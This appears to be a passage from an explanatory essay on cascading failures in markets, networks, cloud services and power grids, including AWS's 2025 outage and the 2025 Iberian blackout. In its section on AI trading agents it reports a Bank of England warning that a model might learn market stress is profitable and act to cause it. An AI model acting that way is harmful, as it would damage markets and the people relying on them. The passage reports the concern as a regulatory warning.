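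The market-wide halt had a different fault, because it relied on an index that could include old prices. Five minutes after the opening, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. The official index used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so it showed a maximum fall of 5.2%, while a large fund tracking the same index fell by 7.8%. The index never reached the 7% threshold for a market-wide halt, so none occurred. This may have done little harm, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, but a more serious fall could have gone undetected for the same reason.

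### China's market-wide halt, January 2016

China's market-wide halt, which took effect at the start of 2016, failed because traders knew its thresholds. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese stocks, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

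The two thresholds were too close together. Anyone who wanted to sell that day knew after the first pause that another 2% fall would prevent them from selling until the next day, so it made sense to sell immediately. If enough people did this, they would cause the closure they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect. The regulator said some investors had sold early for this reason. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, derives the effect from a mathematical model in which prices become more volatile as they approach a halt.

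Two days of trading are not enough to measure how much the prospect of a halt increased selling. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the speed of the second fall on 7 January is hard to explain unless some investors were rushing to sell before trading halted. The US thresholds are further apart. After a halt at 7%, prices must fall to 13% below the previous close to trigger the next one.

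### Why a grid can rarely pause

Exchanges can pause trading because trades can usually wait. When E-mini trading stopped for five seconds, every trader still owned the same contracts, and buyers had time to submit orders. Longer halts do harm investors, especially those who need cash, but a halt does not in itself destroy what they own.

Electricity supply has to match demand throughout any such pause. In the earlier example of an island with 15% too little generation, frequency began to fall at 1.3 hertz per second. At that rate, a five-second pause would lower it by 6.5 hertz, far past the point at which generators disconnect. Stored energy can cover the shortfall for a while, but after that the operator must disconnect customers, which is itself a small blackout.

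### AI trading agents that act alike

Portfolio insurers sold together because they followed similar rules. Trading agents built on the same AI models or trained on the same data might do so too, even if their owners never communicate. A small correlation makes a large difference. If $n$ traders each buy or sell a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their combined order is

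$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)}.$$

If 100 traders each place orders with standard deviation $\sigma$, their combined orders have a standard deviation of $10\sigma$ when they trade independently, because most of the orders cancel out. A correlation of only 0.1 between traders raises this to $33\sigma$, and if they all act identically it is $100\sigma$. No trader can see this change in its own orders, because their standard deviation is $\sigma$ in every case.

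In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, included correlated market behaviour among the AI-related risks that authorities should monitor, and found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks. Both bodies were warning about possible effects, and neither reported a crash caused by AI agents.

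Trading halts would offer some protection, but they work best when a pause brings in people with a different view. In 2010 buyers returned within seconds. If most of the money in a market followed similar models, the agents could reach the same conclusion after a halt and keep selling.

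## Communication networks and cloud services, 1986 to 2026

A trading agent that resumes selling after a halt behaves much like the programs in the first section that kept sending requests to an overloaded server. In several large outages on telephone and computer networks, retries and other recovery routines did more damage than the original fault. The internet also provides the main example of a simple local rule that protects a shared system.

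### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the speed of the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) traced this and later collapses largely to the software that sent the data.

That software splits data into packets and waits for the receiver to acknowledge them. If no acknowledgement arrives within a set time, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. On a busy link, packets wait in a queue and acknowledgements arrive late. Senders then resend packets that are still in the queue, and the duplicates make the queue longer. Jacobson calculated that the timer setting recommended at the time worked only when a link was at most 30% full.

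His remedy changed only the senders:

- A sender measures how much reply times vary, and allows for this before it assumes a loss.
- If it has to resend the same packet more than once, it waits longer each time, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. Engineers call this exponential backoff.
- It limits how many packets it has in transit. It halves the limit after a loss, and raises it by one packet after each round trip without a loss. (After a timeout it actually restarts from a single packet, but it builds up quickly to the halved limit.)

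The limit has to fall by a proportion because congestion can grow exponentially. Jacobson modelled the average queue in time interval $i$ as

$$L_i = N + \gamma L_{i-1},$$

where $N$ is new traffic and $\gamma$ is the share of the last queue that carries over, including the retransmissions it causes. If $N$ is 10 packets and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the queue settles at 20. If $\gamma$ is 1.2, the queue grows without limit until senders cut their traffic at least as fast as it is growing.

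Jacobson tested the rule on four large file transfers that shared one slow link:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Retransmissions | 4,000 of 11,000 packets | 89 of 8,281 packets |
| Share of the link carrying useful data | 75% | Nearly all, after a start-up period |
| Speed of each transfer (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |

The rule works because a sender can learn about the shared link from its own packets. On most routes, far fewer than 1% of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a missing packet almost always meant that a queue somewhere was full. Packet loss, like frequency on a power grid, is a local measurement that reflects the state of a shared system. Unlike a relay, the sender can also adjust how strongly it responds, and data can be sent later.

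However, the rule works only if nearly everyone follows it. Suppose two senders fill a link of 100 units, one using 80 and the other 20. After a loss, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10, and then add equal amounts until the link is full again at 65 and 35. Repeating this after the next loss brings them to 57.5 and 42.5, so their shares converge. If the smaller sender never backs off, it has about 66 units after three losses, and its share keeps growing. A sender therefore gains capacity by removing the rule, as long as others keep it. Few people had a reason to try, because Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels had built the rule into Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system.

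Jacobson acknowledged that senders can keep the total within a network's capacity but can't guarantee fair shares. Only the gateways where streams of traffic meet have enough information to do that. He proposed that gateways discard packets early as a warning, so that a sender taking too much would lose most of its packets. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* says his solution is still in use. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* explains that later versions also treat growing delay as an early sign of congestion.

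### AT&T's long-distance failure, January 1990

On 15 January 1990, about half of the long-distance calls on AT&T's network failed to connect. Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, reported that many of the company's 114 switching stations had essentially frozen. AT&T's own technical account, which Kemp (1990) reposted in *AT&T Crash Statement*, explains how they disabled one another:

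1. A switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, and the network told neighbouring switches to send it none.
2. When it was ready, it began sending calls again. A neighbour that received the first call started updating its records to show that New York was back.
3. Because of a software flaw, the neighbour's signalling processor was vulnerable for several seconds during this update. Two more calls arriving within a hundredth of a second of each other damaged its data, and the processor went out of service to restart.
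4. A duplicate processor took over, but another closely spaced pair of calls disabled that too. The neighbour was now cut off, and the same failure spread to other switches.

The duplicate gave no protection because it ran the same software. AT&T had installed the flawed update in every switch in mid-December so that the switches could reach a backup signalling network more quickly. The student paper *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995) traces the flaw to one misplaced "break" statement, which made the program skip part of its work. According to Burke, the failure sustained itself because each switch that recovered sent out its backlog of calls in a burst, which could disable the switches that received it.

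The fault in New York lasted a few seconds, but AT&T took about nine hours, until 11:30 p.m., to clear the network. Traffic that day was lighter than on a normal Monday. Standard recovery procedures failed, so engineers suspended signalling on the backup links to reduce the number of messages reaching the processors. They removed the update the next day.

### Metastable failures

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave the general name "metastable failures" to outages in which an overload continues after its trigger is gone because the system's own reactions sustain it. They regard the sustaining loop as the root cause, since many different triggers can start the same loop.

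Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 800. A fault stops it for ten seconds. Each client waits one second for an answer before retrying, up to twice. Every request now produces three attempts, so demand reaches 2,400 per second. Engineers then repair the fault, which restores the full capacity of 1,000.

Whether the service recovers depends on how it handles the excess requests. If it rejects them immediately, and rejecting them takes no server capacity, it still completes 1,000 requests per second. The clients it serves stop retrying, so demand falls. If it queues every request, the ten-second fault leaves 21,600 requests waiting, or nearly 22 seconds of work. By the time the server reaches a request, the client has stopped waiting for the answer. The server is fully busy but serves nobody, so every client uses all three attempts.

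| Seconds after the repair | Demand if the server refuses the excess | Demand if the server queues everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 1,733 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 1,336 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 1,086 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 879 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 800 | 2,400 |

With a queue, the overload ends only if new requests fall below 333 per second, because three times that rate is just under the service's capacity of 1,000. Huang and colleagues call the service stable below 333 and vulnerable above it. At 800 it looks healthy, with 20% of its capacity unused, but to end an overload operators have to turn away more than half of its customers for a while or discard the queue.

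Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 that they judged to describe metastable failures, then added one case from Twitter. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade were metastable. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM in 2021 lasted more than three days. Engineers had to reduce the load directly in over half of the cases. Companies tend to publish reports only on serious incidents, so the failures in the survey probably lasted longer than typical metastable failures.

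Such a failure can also take forms other than overload. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to loops in which each component responds to a shock by stabilising itself and thereby destabilises another. The paper examines an internal report from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. The incident involved a cluster manager, an automatic controller designed to keep enough servers running, and the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

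### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out and that many other AWS services use. On the night of 19 October 2025, its address in Northern Virginia disappeared from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The database was still working, but programs couldn't find it.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to the automation that maintains the address records. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that lists where each address should point. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the others can carry on if one fails. That night the sequence was:

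1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays as it worked through the addresses.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor quickly applied one of the latest and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
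4. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which emptied the address record. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

The delayed Enactor acted on an old measurement, like the controller in the first section whose reading was a minute late. Checking the plan's age again just before each change would probably have stopped it. The service ran more than one Enactor in case one failed, which also made it possible for two to conflict.

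Engineers restored the record after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted another 12 hours:

| Time (PDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming work and start restarting the system that manages physical servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | That system works again, but a backlog of network settings starts to build up |
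| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

The longest delays came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management system keeps a lease with each physical server, a record of recent contact that expires unless renewed. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was down during the night. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but this took so long that attempts timed out before they finished and the system queued them again. AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after its trigger had ended. Engineers had no established recovery procedure, so they proceeded cautiously.

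Another automatic controller, the health checker, then made things worse. It tests load balancers and the servers behind them, and takes failing ones out of service. It was testing new virtual servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the checks. The extra work slowed the checker, and the delayed checks triggered automatic failovers that removed still more capacity. The checker could not distinguish a broken server from one waiting for its settings, just as some relays cannot distinguish heavy load from a short circuit. Turning the automation off solved this part of the problem.

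Virtual servers that were already running kept working throughout, which limited the damage. But many services that depended on DynamoDB or on new virtual servers failed. Some people calling businesses that used AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence, and AWS customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours.

### The disruptions of November 2026

Three large disruptions in five days led to speculation that an AI was attacking the United States. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' transactions on 16 November.

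Microsoft's outage lasted nearly 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* summarises the preliminary report, in which the company attributed the outage to a bug that had been in its network gateway servers since July. About 14% of the capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason, so each remaining server was carrying about 16% more than usual when a routine switch-over of Microsoft Teams sent more traffic through the gateways. As servers stopped responding, their load moved to the others, as in the example of the three power lines, and at the worst point more than 80% were unresponsive.

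The FAA's ground stop lasted about four hours. A contractor had been installing a router at a radio site in Arkansas, and old telecommunications equipment became unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. According to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*, communications failed at 17 of the country's 22 major air traffic control centres. The FAA stabilised the network by blocking the Arkansas site and a radar facility in Texas. The connection attempts resemble a retry storm, but investigators had not yet established what caused them.

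JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* described the three incidents as unrelated.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave the speculation some encouragement when he told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected "SI", or superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he also said he was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. The question was reasonable, since AI agents do operate some infrastructure, but Microsoft said that its outage had nothing to do with them, and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". By mid-November nobody had produced evidence to the contrary, although both investigations were still preliminary.

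### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can't rely on testing to find these failures. AT&T had tested its update rigorously in the laboratory, but not with the combination of events that occurred in January. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues) argues that there are too many combinations of conditions to test for metastable failures without first narrowing them down. Most remedies therefore limit how far a failure can go, whatever starts it.

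The most direct remedy is to limit total retries to a share of normal traffic. If retries in the earlier example could add no more than 10%, demand would peak at 880 instead of 2,400. The ten-second fault would leave a queue of 8,800 requests, which the server would clear in a little over a minute. Limiting each request to a few attempts is less effective, as the example shows, and the attempts multiply when services call one another. If three programs in a chain each make up to three attempts, the service at the end can receive 27 requests for one customer's request.

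When retries are limited, some requests fail that would have succeeded on another attempt. If one attempt in 100 fails at random, allowing two retries reduces failures to one request in a million. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, warns in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* that this makes retries attractive to a team that watches its daily error rate, even though they make a large outage more likely. Lowering that rate is also a local objective, and the team's measurements don't include the risk of a metastable failure.

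Random delays prevent clients from retrying at the same time. If 2,000 clients lose contact together and try again exactly one second later, the service receives 2,000 extra requests at once. If each picks a random moment in the next 20 seconds, the service receives only about 100 extra requests per second, and total demand stays at 900 per second. However, people whose requests would have succeeded immediately wait longer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that exponential backoff eliminated the retry storm in their model. But backoff in a cloud service is weaker than Jacobson's full rule because it slows only the retries. Under Jacobson's rule, a computer sending a large file also sends its new data more slowly after a loss, whereas new customers keep arriving at a website because they don't know that others are waiting.

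A server can protect itself from clients it doesn't control by refusing excess work. After the October outage, AWS planned to do this in one of its systems by limiting incoming work based on queue length. Some customers then get an immediate error, and refusing their requests still uses some capacity. The server also has to choose which requests to refuse. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to serve first attempts before retries, which can prevent the failure without the delays of backoff. Brooker cautions that many systems have no clear order of priority, or have one that the business would not accept.

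Operators can divide a service into cells, which are copies with their own servers, data and customers, to limit how many customers are affected when a failure occurs. With ten equal cells, a failure confined to one affects a tenth of the customers. Cells can't share spare capacity, however, so they need more of it in total. If requests arrive independently at an average of 800 per second, one large service needs capacity for about 885 per second to cover fluctuations of three standard deviations. Ten cells averaging 80 requests per second each need capacity for about 107, or 1,068 in total, about 21% more than the single service.

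Dividing a system into cells also contains a failure only if the cells don't share a hidden weakness. AT&T's 114 switches were separate machines with the same flaw. AWS divides its services into regions, and when DynamoDB failed in Northern Virginia, it continued to work in the others. But for about an hour and a half, some customers of AWS's Redshift data service could not log in in any region, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Within that region, AWS used a single DNS plan because it made capacity much simpler to manage.

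## Wind, solar and voltage control, 2016 to 2026

Thousands of separate wind turbines and solar plants can share a hidden weakness, as AT&T's switches did, because software controls how they respond to the grid. A solar panel produces direct current, and an inverter converts this to alternating current by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. Large batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through similar electronics.

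When frequency falls, a conventional generator's heavy rotor immediately slows and releases some of its energy, whatever its controllers do. An inverter has no rotor, so its response depends on software that measures the voltage, calculates the frequency from it, and sets how much current to supply and when to stop. Manufacturers often ship every unit of a model with the same default settings, and grid rules set the same limits for many owners. One bad setting can therefore affect all of these inverters, although a single software update may also correct it.

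### Two warnings in 2016

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes brought down transmission lines in South Australia and caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. Wind farms were supplying 883 MW, nearly half of the state's demand. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) found that the turbines rode through the first dips as intended. But many had a preset limit on how many dips they would ride through in a short period, to protect them from repeated stress. When turbines at nine wind farms reached that limit, the farms cut their output by a combined 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

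The main link from the neighbouring state of Victoria made up the difference until its protection system disconnected it. Frequency then fell too fast for automatic load shedding to help, and about 850,000 customers lost power. The market operator, which also ran the grid, had not known that the turbines could ride through only a limited number of dips. Its modelling indicated that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept generating. The wind farms soon changed their settings so the turbines could ride through more dips.

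Six weeks earlier, on 16 August, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. After one of them, solar output fell by 1,178 MW. NERC's report on the disturbance (2017) attributed about 700 MW of this loss to inverters that had calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, although the grid's actual frequency stayed above 59.8 hertz.

The short circuit had distorted the voltage wave. At 60 hertz each wave lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so a disturbance that delays the end of one wave by 1 millisecond lowers the frequency calculated from that wave alone to 56.6 hertz. The inverters tripped after 10 milliseconds, less than the length of one wave. Most of the other lost output came from inverters that stopped supplying current because the voltage had fallen below 90% of normal.

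The manufacturer lengthened the delay on the frequency trip to several seconds. In October 2017, another fire caused short circuits. No inverters tripped on a false frequency reading, but the grid still lost about 900 MW of solar output, partly because inverters tripped on very brief voltage spikes. The western US grid was large enough to absorb both losses.

### How Spain controlled voltage

High voltage did far more damage on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that replaced UCTE, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years, and the first caused by overvoltage.

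A surplus of reactive power raises voltage, and lightly loaded transmission lines add to that surplus. A line produces reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of its voltage and consumes it roughly in proportion to the square of its current. Suppose a busy line produces 60 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and consumes 80. If its current halves, it still produces 60 but consumes only 20, so instead of drawing 20 Mvar from the grid it supplies 40, which other equipment has to absorb.

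Spain mostly used three kinds of equipment for this:

- **Conventional power stations** had to adjust their reactive power as voltage changed. The rule required them to match a reference value for at least 75% of the time, but it did not specify how quickly they should respond, and there was no financial penalty for missing the target.
- **Shunt reactors** are large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators in the control room connected and disconnected them by hand.
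- **Renewable plants** ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in a set ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was.

The difference between a power station that regulates voltage and a plant at fixed power factor is clear from the formulas. If $Q$ is the reactive power absorbed, $P$ the output and $V$ the voltage,

$$Q = K(V - V_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{with voltage control}, \qquad Q = P\tan\varphi \quad \text{at fixed power factor}.$$

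Voltage control uses feedback, as a thermostat does, to keep voltage near a target. Fixed power factor control sets a plant's reactive power in proportion to its active power, regardless of voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, $\tan\varphi$ is about 0.2, so a group of plants that cuts its output by 500 MW also absorbs about 100 Mvar less, even if voltage is already too high.

Spain made this choice in its rules. According to a presentation by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025), Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used the capability.

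The margin for error was also small. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) grids between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, explains that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The grid could therefore be within its limits while some generators were close to disconnecting.

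### The oscillations and the response to them

On the morning of 28 April 2025, Spain had fewer power stations regulating voltage than planned. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) recounts that a unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, concluded from its security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

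At 12:03 p.m., power and voltage across the peninsula began to swing up and down about every 1.6 seconds. The swings lasted nearly five minutes and changed the voltage by up to 30 kV. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (2025) traced them to a solar plant in Badajoz, in the south-west, that was producing about 250 MW. Red Eléctrica suspected a fault in one of the plant's internal controls. The panel likewise attributed the swings to unstable converters in southern Spain.

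A slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with one swing every five seconds. This was a well-known pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other. Red Eléctrica thought the first oscillation might have triggered it.

Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure and stopped both oscillations, but several of their actions raised the voltage:

- They reconnected transmission lines to tie the grid together more strongly. The extra lines also spread the current more thinly.
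- They cut scheduled exports to France from 2,300 to 1,000 MW, and those to Portugal by 545 MW, which reduced the load on the lines.
- They disconnected shunt reactors because voltage was low during the swings. When voltage rose again they began to reconnect them, but by 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service.

They also switched the direct-current link to France to a constant flow of 1,000 MW, which helped to damp the oscillations.

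Red Eléctrica recognised that its margin for controlling voltage was shrinking and asked for another gas-fired unit in Andalusia. The unit needed an hour and a half to connect, and the blackout happened before it could.

### Ninety seconds

At 12:32 p.m. the oscillations had stopped and voltage was below 420 kV. Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Red Eléctrica attributed such reductions to plants following new schedules, and noted that inverter-based plants can respond to a change in market price within seconds. Responding that fast benefits a plant financially, but because the plants operated at fixed power factor, they also stopped absorbing reactive power within seconds, and voltage started to rise.

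Smaller plants contributed too. According to Power Magazine, 208 MW of wind and solar on local networks reduced output or disconnected, and demand on the main grid rose by about 317 MW. Part of that rise probably came from rooftop solar panels disconnecting because of high voltage, which left households drawing more power from the grid.

| Time (CEST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
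| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips on low frequency |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the grid collapses |

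Including the earlier losses on local networks, Spain had lost more than 2,500 MW by 12:33:18. No plant in Portugal had yet disconnected.

The plants near Granada were absorbing 165 Mvar when their transformer tripped. The voltage on the 400 kV side rose from just under 418 to 424 kV. Losing their output also reduced the northward flow of power, so the lines consumed less reactive power. A plant that disconnects to protect itself from high voltage can therefore raise the voltage for every plant still connected.

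Suppose four plants have relays that disconnect them at 430, 434, 438 and 442 kV, and the voltage reaches 431. If each trip raises it by 5 kV, the first trip takes it to 436, the second to 441 and the third to 446, so all four plants disconnect. If each trip adds only 2 kV, the first takes the voltage to 433 and the cascade stops. When the limits are evenly spaced, the branching ratio is the rise per trip divided by the gap between limits, which is 1.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Plants that regulated voltage would lower the ratio, because those still connected would absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose.

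### Did the plants disconnect too early?

The Granada transformer tripped when the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, well within limits. Its relay measured voltage on the other side of the transformer, which is nominally 220 kV. Red Eléctrica inferred that the transformer's adjustable ratio was still set for the lower voltages of a few minutes earlier. For instance, a ratio that gave 235 kV when the grid was at 395 kV would give 249 kV when the grid reached 418 kV, above the 245 kV operating limit on that side. The relay would then have responded correctly to the voltage it measured.

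What happened in Badajoz is less clear. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), which summarises the panel's earlier factual report, gives a reading of 435.4 kV at the moment of the first trip there. However, the trip may have affected that reading, and Gouverneur gives readings of 430 to 434 kV from slightly earlier. Red Eléctrica classed the trips as improper.

The final report found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some relays were set to trip below the voltage that generators had to withstand, and some tripped without delay, so a brief spike was enough to trigger them. A Spanish order of 2020 requires the generators it covers to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour and up to 480 kV briefly. Red Eléctrica stressed that these are minimum requirements and that generators need not disconnect on reaching them. A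 relay set exactly at the minimum may trip too early because of measurement error.

Red Eléctrica (2026) counts at least nine incorrect disconnections in the final report, and Digital Substation counts at least ten. The true number is uncertain because some owners had no recordings of the moment their plants tripped. The panel acknowledged that it could not identify the cause of those trips (quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, 2026). It also could not establish the exact order of some events because not all the equipment had accurately synchronised clocks.

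### Why load shedding did not help

The trips removed supply as well as reactive absorption, so frequency fell while voltage rose. Frequency-based load shedding, the standard defence since 1965, was ineffective against that combination. In Spain, relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of hydroelectric pumps at 49.5 hertz and another 588 MW at 49.3 hertz, then began disconnecting customers at 49.0 hertz. The panel confirmed that the load-shedding schemes in Spain and Portugal had operated as designed.

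Disconnecting customers reduces a shortage of supply, but it also raises voltage by lightening the load on the lines and removing equipment that was consuming reactive power. More generators then trip, which recreates the shortage. The relays measured only frequency, so they could not detect whether they were making the high voltage worse. Many local circuits also had solar panels, and disconnecting those circuits removes solar output along with demand.

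Red Eléctrica said that load shedding had raised voltage further, mainly in the northern half of Spain. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that load shedding generally tends to worsen overvoltage on grids with too little voltage control. Neither quantifies the effect in Spain. Load shedding cannot have started the cascade, because frequency reached the first shedding threshold only after the major trips in the south-west.

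The rotors of additional conventional generators would have slowed the fall in frequency, but the panel tested the effect of this extra rotating mass and found that it would not have kept the peninsula in step with the rest of Europe. Conventional plants also tripped, including a gas-fired unit in eastern Spain at 49.5 hertz, when the voltage at its substation was 419.6 kV, and several nuclear units at still lower frequencies.

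The direct-current link also worsened Spain's shortage of generation at the end. Its constant-power mode had steadied the grid at 12:20, but it did not adjust to the shortage thirteen minutes later, so the link kept sending 1,000 MW to France.

Portugal's grid was fully back in service at 12:22 a.m. the next day, and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m. Some attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid independently failed, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Failures in the telephone systems of local network companies and generators slowed the work, as communications failures had in Italy in 2003.

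### Who was responsible

The panel's task did not include assigning legal responsibility, and the parties draw different conclusions from its findings. Red Eléctrica says that it followed the rules and others did not. It argues that its planning satisfied the N-1 criterion, whereas the incorrect disconnections amounted to losing at least nine components. It also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen if certain conventional power stations absorbed more reactive power.

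The simulations are good evidence that better performance by those stations would have been enough. The count of nine is less persuasive, because the N-1 criterion treats each loss of a component as a separate event. Rising voltage linked these trips, which made them much more likely to happen together than nine independent failures.

The companies that own conventional power stations have emphasised how few of those stations Red Eléctrica had scheduled. Two of them, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, which drew on the panel's factual report and on data from the companies. EPRI found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled fewer units able to control voltage than on any other day in 2025. It counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. It also questioned whether the reference values for conventional stations allowed for their technical limits, especially at nuclear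 plants.

EPRI listened to recordings of Red Eléctrica's operators discussing the shortage of voltage control in the south. The operators mentioned the market's merit order, which calls on the cheapest plants first, as an obstacle to getting more voltage control. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they could override it. The funders had an interest in these findings, and EPRI says it does not assign blame. But more units could have absorbed more reactive power, so the simulations Red Eléctrica cites are compatible with the companies' complaint.

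In its June 2025 report, the Spanish government held the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, partly responsible. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the government's findings included miscalculations by the operator and a chain of disconnections, and ruled out a cyberattack. The government also rejected claims that dependence on renewable energy had exposed the grid to a blackout, according to Maturana and Blackburn (2026).

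ENTSO-E's chair, Damián Cortinas, took a similar view of renewables. Science Media Centre Spain quoted him as saying that the problem was voltage control, "regardless of the type of generation". He is right about the technology, since inverters can regulate voltage quickly. But on that day renewable plants had displaced many of the stations that regulated voltage, and the rules did not require the renewable plants to do it instead.

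### What the panel recommended

PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) counts 23 recommendations, 13 of them linked directly to the causes of the blackout. The main ones match the weaknesses closely:

| Weakness | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Renewable plants at fixed power factor | Use voltage control wherever possible |
| Abrupt changes in plants' output | Make the changes more gradual |
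| Reactors switched by hand | Switch them automatically |
| Operation at up to 435 kV | Keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kV |
| Relays that trip too early | Check settings, and investigate unexpected trips in normal operation |
| Rooftop solar that trips on high voltage | Require small units to ride through it |
| Load shedding that responds only to frequency | Design defences that detect fast changes in voltage |

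Several of these make a local controller respond to the needs of the whole grid without waiting for a central operator. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022 that led 35 reactive-power devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. But it warns that designers have to size and place such devices carefully, because automatic switching could otherwise leave voltage too high or too low. A tighter voltage range also costs more money, because keeping voltage below 420 kV takes more equipment, or more generators running, than keeping it below 435 kV.

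Spain had begun to change its rules before the panel finished. Its energy regulator approved a new voltage-control procedure in June 2025, and EPRI reported that Red Eléctrica planned to start using voltage control from renewable plants in the last quarter of that year. In March 2026, Red Eléctrica said that many of the panel's recommendations were already in place or under way in Spain. It promised to study the rest and carry out those that were feasible and within its control. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel's mandate did not include monitoring whether anyone follows them.

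## Data centres that leave the grid together, 2024 to 2026

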